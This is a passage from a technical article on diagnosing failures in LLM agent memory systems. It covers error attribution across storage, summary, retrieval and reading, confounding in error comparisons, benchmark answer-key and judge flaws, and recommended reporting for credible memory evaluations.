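The first check that fails determines the type of error. In one test, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory included the hobby and a vague remark about his focus, but lost the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model hedged instead of saying no. This is a summary error, like recording a hotel price without the day it applies to.

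Garg and colleagues tested mem0, A-Mem, SimpleMem and StructMem, a system that builds a knowledge graph. Different tasks exposed different stages:

| Task | Usual failure |
|---|---|
| Remember a condition spread over several sentences | Summary |
| Recall several preferences that are all true | Retrieval |
| Remember details from a long description of a person | Summary, but storage for mem0 |
| Follow a chain of facts | Retrieval |

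StructMem did well on conditions and chains but badly on coexisting preferences, while mem0 did the opposite. A baseline that stored every conversation word for word could not make storage or summary errors, but it was weakest on chains and coexisting preferences, which require finding several records. Using a stronger language model in the memory systems helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

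Retrieving more records mainly helped with coexisting preferences. It also caused the one clear case of recall from the wrong context. Some questions named a person who had no records in memory, and retrieving more records brought in more descriptions of other people. The model sometimes said it did not remember the person, then answered using someone else's habits. *EvalMem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which fetching more candidates reduced misses but increased noise.

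MemFail counts those answers as reasoning errors. Its definition of retrieval failure includes returning similar but inappropriate records, but its retrieval check tests only whether the needed record was returned. Investigators studying interference therefore need a separate check for similar but inappropriate ones.

The judge agreed with human labels in 358 of 364 cases, but that sample contained no reasoning errors, so it does not show how well the judge detects them. Storage and summary errors can also be hard to tell apart. One published example of a "storage failure" concerns a pet that watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill. The memory recorded the habit but omitted "only", which is a summary error under MemFail's own rules.

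Correct answers need checking too, because retrieval may have failed even when the answer is right. In another example, the model was asked what colour blood turns in air, and the search returned a memory about fortune cookies. The model answered correctly from general knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent 200 questions about hotel prices and then checks the logs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent always answers wrongly when the needed fact does not reach the reader.

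| What happened to the fact | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | 20 | 20 |
| Stored but not retrieved | 54 | 54 |
| Retrieved with a rival | 60 | 27 |
| Retrieved without a rival | 66 | 6 |

The agent got 107 questions wrong, and half of those errors came from the search. Among the 126 facts that reached the reader, the error rate was 45% with a rival and 9% without one. Rivals seem to raise the error rate by 36 percentage points.

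But the two rates come from different questions. Rivals turn up when the agent has priced the same hotel many times, and such questions may also involve vaguer records or more price changes. The same totals could arise even if rivals did nothing at all:

| | Hard questions | Wrong | Easy questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rival | 54 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Without a rival | 12 | 6 | 54 | 0 |

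Here the agent misses half of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, with or without a rival. The gap exists only because the top row has a larger share of hard questions.

To test whether rivals cause errors, the investigator can rerun the 60 questions with only the rivals replaced, each by an unrelated record of similar length. This keeps the prompt length and the position of the correct record the same. Suppose 18 wrong answers become right and 2 right answers become wrong, so that errors fall from 27 to 11. If removing rivals made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur about once in 2,500 tests. The remaining error rate of 18% is still twice the 9% for questions that never had a rival, so part of the original gap may exist because these 60 questions are harder.

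The reverse test adds competing information to a prompt that has none, as Murshed did with single outdated statements. Jiang and colleagues add to the search results the two most similar records from below the cutoff. As a control, they add the two least similar records instead, which separates the effect of similarity from the effect of extra text.

The unchanged prompts also need a second run, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When Jiang and colleagues planted various errors in a memory, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring the planted fact corrected 209 of them, but another 55 were chance changes or also occurred under the control.

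### How much would each repair gain?

Counting errors by the first failed stage does not show which repair would help most. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) measures this by asking the same questions under three conditions. Let $a_{\text{normal}}$ be the agent's ordinary accuracy, $a_{\text{stored}}$ its accuracy when the reader receives the right stored records, and $a_{\text{raw}}$ its accuracy when the reader receives the original text. Then

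$$L_{\text{search}} = a_{\text{stored}} - a_{\text{normal}}, \qquad L_{\text{writing}} = a_{\text{raw}} - a_{\text{stored}}, \qquad L_{\text{reader}} = 1 - a_{\text{raw}}$$

In the worked example, ordinary accuracy is 46.5%, and the reader was right on 74% of the facts it received. If that rate held, perfect search would raise accuracy to about 66%, and adding perfect writing would raise it to 74%. The losses are 20 points for search, 7 for writing and 26 for the reader. The reader now accounts for the largest loss because it would have got some of the 54 unretrieved facts wrong even if it had received them. As with *MINTEval*'s error split, the shares depend on the order in which one repairs the stages. The paper cautions that such tests locate likely failures but do not fully prove their cause.

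*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence of conditions but keeps the competing records. Its perfect search returns the right record along with its competitors, without marking which is right. Any remaining errors can therefore include choosing the wrong record, and another run without the competitors would separate those errors from other reading mistakes.

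Results from one test do not carry over to another. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of 467 failures in a small model that handles text and images. Of those 394, 38% came from answering, 34% from retrieval, 18% from writing and 10% from updating. Reasoning errors were rare in MemFail, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents use their memories appropriately, found that 61–62% of errors by mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the search had returned the right memory.

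### Benchmark scores that mislead

A wrong answer key or a lenient judge can distort the score being diagnosed. Penfield Labs, which makes a memory product, reported in *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) that 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) were wrong. Human annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate, 19 out of 314. A perfect system marked strictly against the key would score about 93.6%, so small differences between systems above 90% mean little.

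The audit also found that the automatic judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers that were on topic. Recall from the wrong context also produces wrong answers that are on topic, although a judge may detect a wrong price more easily than a vague description. If a judge accepted 63% of the 107 errors in the worked example, the agent's measured accuracy would be 80% instead of 46.5%.

Other checks look more reassuring, but a high average can hide the judge's weakness on the cases that matter here. In *EvalMem*, the judge agreed with people on 96.7% of 120 randomly chosen answers. Shi and colleagues measured 93% agreement when they treated partly correct answers as acceptable, but 80% when the judge had to separate correct, partly correct and incorrect ones. The disagreements included answers that named the right entity but left out a required qualifier, such as "Day 2". A random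 sample may contain few such answers. In the records behind *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), a score of zero could mean a wrong answer, a badly formatted reply from the judge or a failed request.

Even with a correct answer key, it can be unclear what a test measures. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* presents BRIDGE, a deliberately simple memory system that stores the original text and a short note for each stretch of conversation. It searches by keywords and embeddings and returns the ten best stretches in chronological order. On LongMemEval-S, BRIDGE scored within 1.4 points of the best published system, which is inside the margin of error. On BEAM, another test of long conversations, it scored slightly higher than the best published system. On a third, EverMemBench, it beat the best memory system by about six points. These tests therefore give little reason to prefer more elaborate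 designs.

The researchers then wrote five probes in which the user asks for new work and never mentions the memory it depends on. In one, a user remarks in passing that every public endpoint of a web service needs rate limiting. Later the user asks for a new endpoint, and the answer passes only if the agent adds the limit. The table shows pass rates:

| Probe | mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Strong model, full history |
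|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | 40% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| Respect a ban | 75% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 95% |
| Follow a style shown only by example | 46% | 47% | 76% | 81% | 95% |
| Follow a procedure shown only by example | 50% | 55% | 49% | 88% | 84% |
| Keep applying a rule over five turns | 55% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 95% |

Every memory system scored below 50% on at least one probe. With only 20 scenarios each, differences of less than about 15 points mean little, but the gaps between LangMem and BRIDGE are much larger. LangMem stores a rule as a separate fact, which makes the rule easy to notice, but LangMem loses patterns that nobody states.

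BRIDGE's failures on stated rules show why each stage needs a separate check. Its search found the rule in all 20 scenarios, so better retrieval could not have prevented these failures. In a later run, BRIDGE passed 52.6% of the time. Moving standing rules to the top of the prompt raised the pass rate to 94.7%, while an extra generic summary lowered it to 40.0%. A reading error can therefore be caused partly by the memory system, which chooses which excerpts to show and how to present them. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) makes the same point.

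LangMem's pass rate on the probe fell from 83.3% to 61.5% with more unrelated sessions, then to 42.9%, about level with BRIDGE, with sessions on topics close to the rule. This suggests that a rule stored as a separate fact stands out only when the other sessions contain nothing similar, though the margins of error are wide.

### Relevant evidence can be incomplete

Finding one relevant record may not be enough. To give the current Day 2 price, the reader needs records showing the amount, the day it applies to and whether a later message changed it. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a memory system called Nemori on LoCoMo. Nemori kept nearly all the original conversation, but its search found all the required evidence for only 68.8% of questions. When it did, about 93% of Nemori's answers were correct.

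Their own system, QEMem, identifies what a question requires, searches summaries, facts and original messages, and searches again if something seems missing. Using the same stored memories, it covered all the evidence for 92.8% of questions and raised accuracy from 80.7% to 91.4%. Almost all the net gain came from questions where Nemori's evidence had been incomplete. A plain search that gave the reader as much text as QEMem reached 85.7%, so about half the gain did not require the more elaborate method.

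*From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits questions into separate demands. For example, "What activities helped Melanie relax and when?" requires the activities, their effect on Melanie and their dates. The system ReadAgent got 99.87% of the annotated sources into its prompt, but met every demand for only 41.2% of 250 questions. We can't subtract one figure from the other because they use different denominators, but the high source coverage clearly overstated how complete the evidence was.

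Liu and colleagues tested whether better evidence would fix wrong answers by giving the reader evidence that people had checked. The checked evidence alone corrected 46.5% of 869 errors, and adding it to the original context corrected 54.8%. For one system, MIRIX, the checked evidence worked better alone, so something in the original context may have interfered.

Liu and colleagues found that their own system answered 97% of questions correctly when the evidence was complete and 57% when it was not. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between 45% and 9% in the worked example, because questions with incomplete evidence may be harder for other reasons. Liu and colleagues do not treat the gap as causal. Coverage also doesn't measure whether rivals are present, so a prompt can contain all the right evidence and still include the Day 1 price. Contamination@k checks for this, but only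 for outdated versions of a fact.

### Reliability as memory grows

A test on one fixed history cannot show how performance changes after months of use. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence for each LongMemEval question fixed and added up to 400 irrelevant sessions, increasing the average history from 4,200 tokens to about a million. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the agent had called its memory at most twice.

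| Agent's model | HippoRAG, none added | HippoRAG, 400 added | LiCoMemory, none added | LiCoMemory, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 63.5% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG's score fell by 16 to 20 points although the evidence stayed in its memory throughout. LiCoMemory's score hardly changed, but with the smallest model it was low from the start, often because the agent searched too many times.

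The call limit can change which system ranks higher. With Qwen3-8B and 400 added sessions, HippoRAG beat LiCoMemory 58.2% to 52.2% under a two-call limit, but LiCoMemory won 63.1% to 58.2% under a five-call limit. Two versions of another system, MemOS, scored below 3% with Qwen3-32B, but one mostly used too many calls and the other mostly gave wrong answers within the limit. A higher limit would not have helped either version much if the extra searches also ended in wrong answers, so evaluators should report both the call limit and the type of failure.

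The same experiment on LoCoMo produced drops of at most 3.2 points, so the size of the effect depends on the test. The experiment also doesn't show how much of HippoRAG's loss came from interference, because it did not control how many of the added sessions resembled the evidence.

### What a credible test should report

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Entity reuse | How many goals or episodes involve the entity in the question |
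| Number of rivals | How many similar facts belong to another context, and how many are outdated |
| Lookback distance | How many steps and tokens separate the fact from the question |
| History length | Results at several lengths, with the number of rivals held fixed |
| Retrieval budget | The limits on records, tokens and searches |
| Full-context baseline | The same reader's score on whole histories that fit in its window |
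| Check on the judge | Agreement with people, including on plausible wrong answers |

A label such as "multi-hop" or "long-term" cannot replace these numbers. For example, Peng and colleagues found few bridge entities in LoCoMo's multi-hop questions.

The simplest way to separate the effects of length and interference is to build four versions of each history, short and long, with and without competitors. Suppose accuracy is 90% on short histories without competitors, 85% on long ones without competitors and 70% on short ones with competitors. If the two effects added up, accuracy on long histories with competitors would be 65%. A result of 45% would mean that competitors do more damage in long histories, which measuring each effect alone would not reveal. Zhu and colleagues' test generator can vary the number of competitors and the length of the history separately. It also measures interference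 on facts that never change, so stale answers are not mistaken for interference.

The full-context baseline shows whether a memory system does better than rereading the whole history. The comparison is fair only if the model receives the full history, and several models received a shortened one on the long set of CAME-Bench. A run with no history is also useful because a model may be able to answer some questions without memory, as *DolphinBench* (2026) points out.

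For questions with a short, exact answer, such as a price, a fixed rule can score the answer instead of an automatic judge. Zhu and colleagues score all their questions this way. If a test needs a judge, the sample that people check should include answers taken from another day, outdated answers and answers that omit the qualifier.
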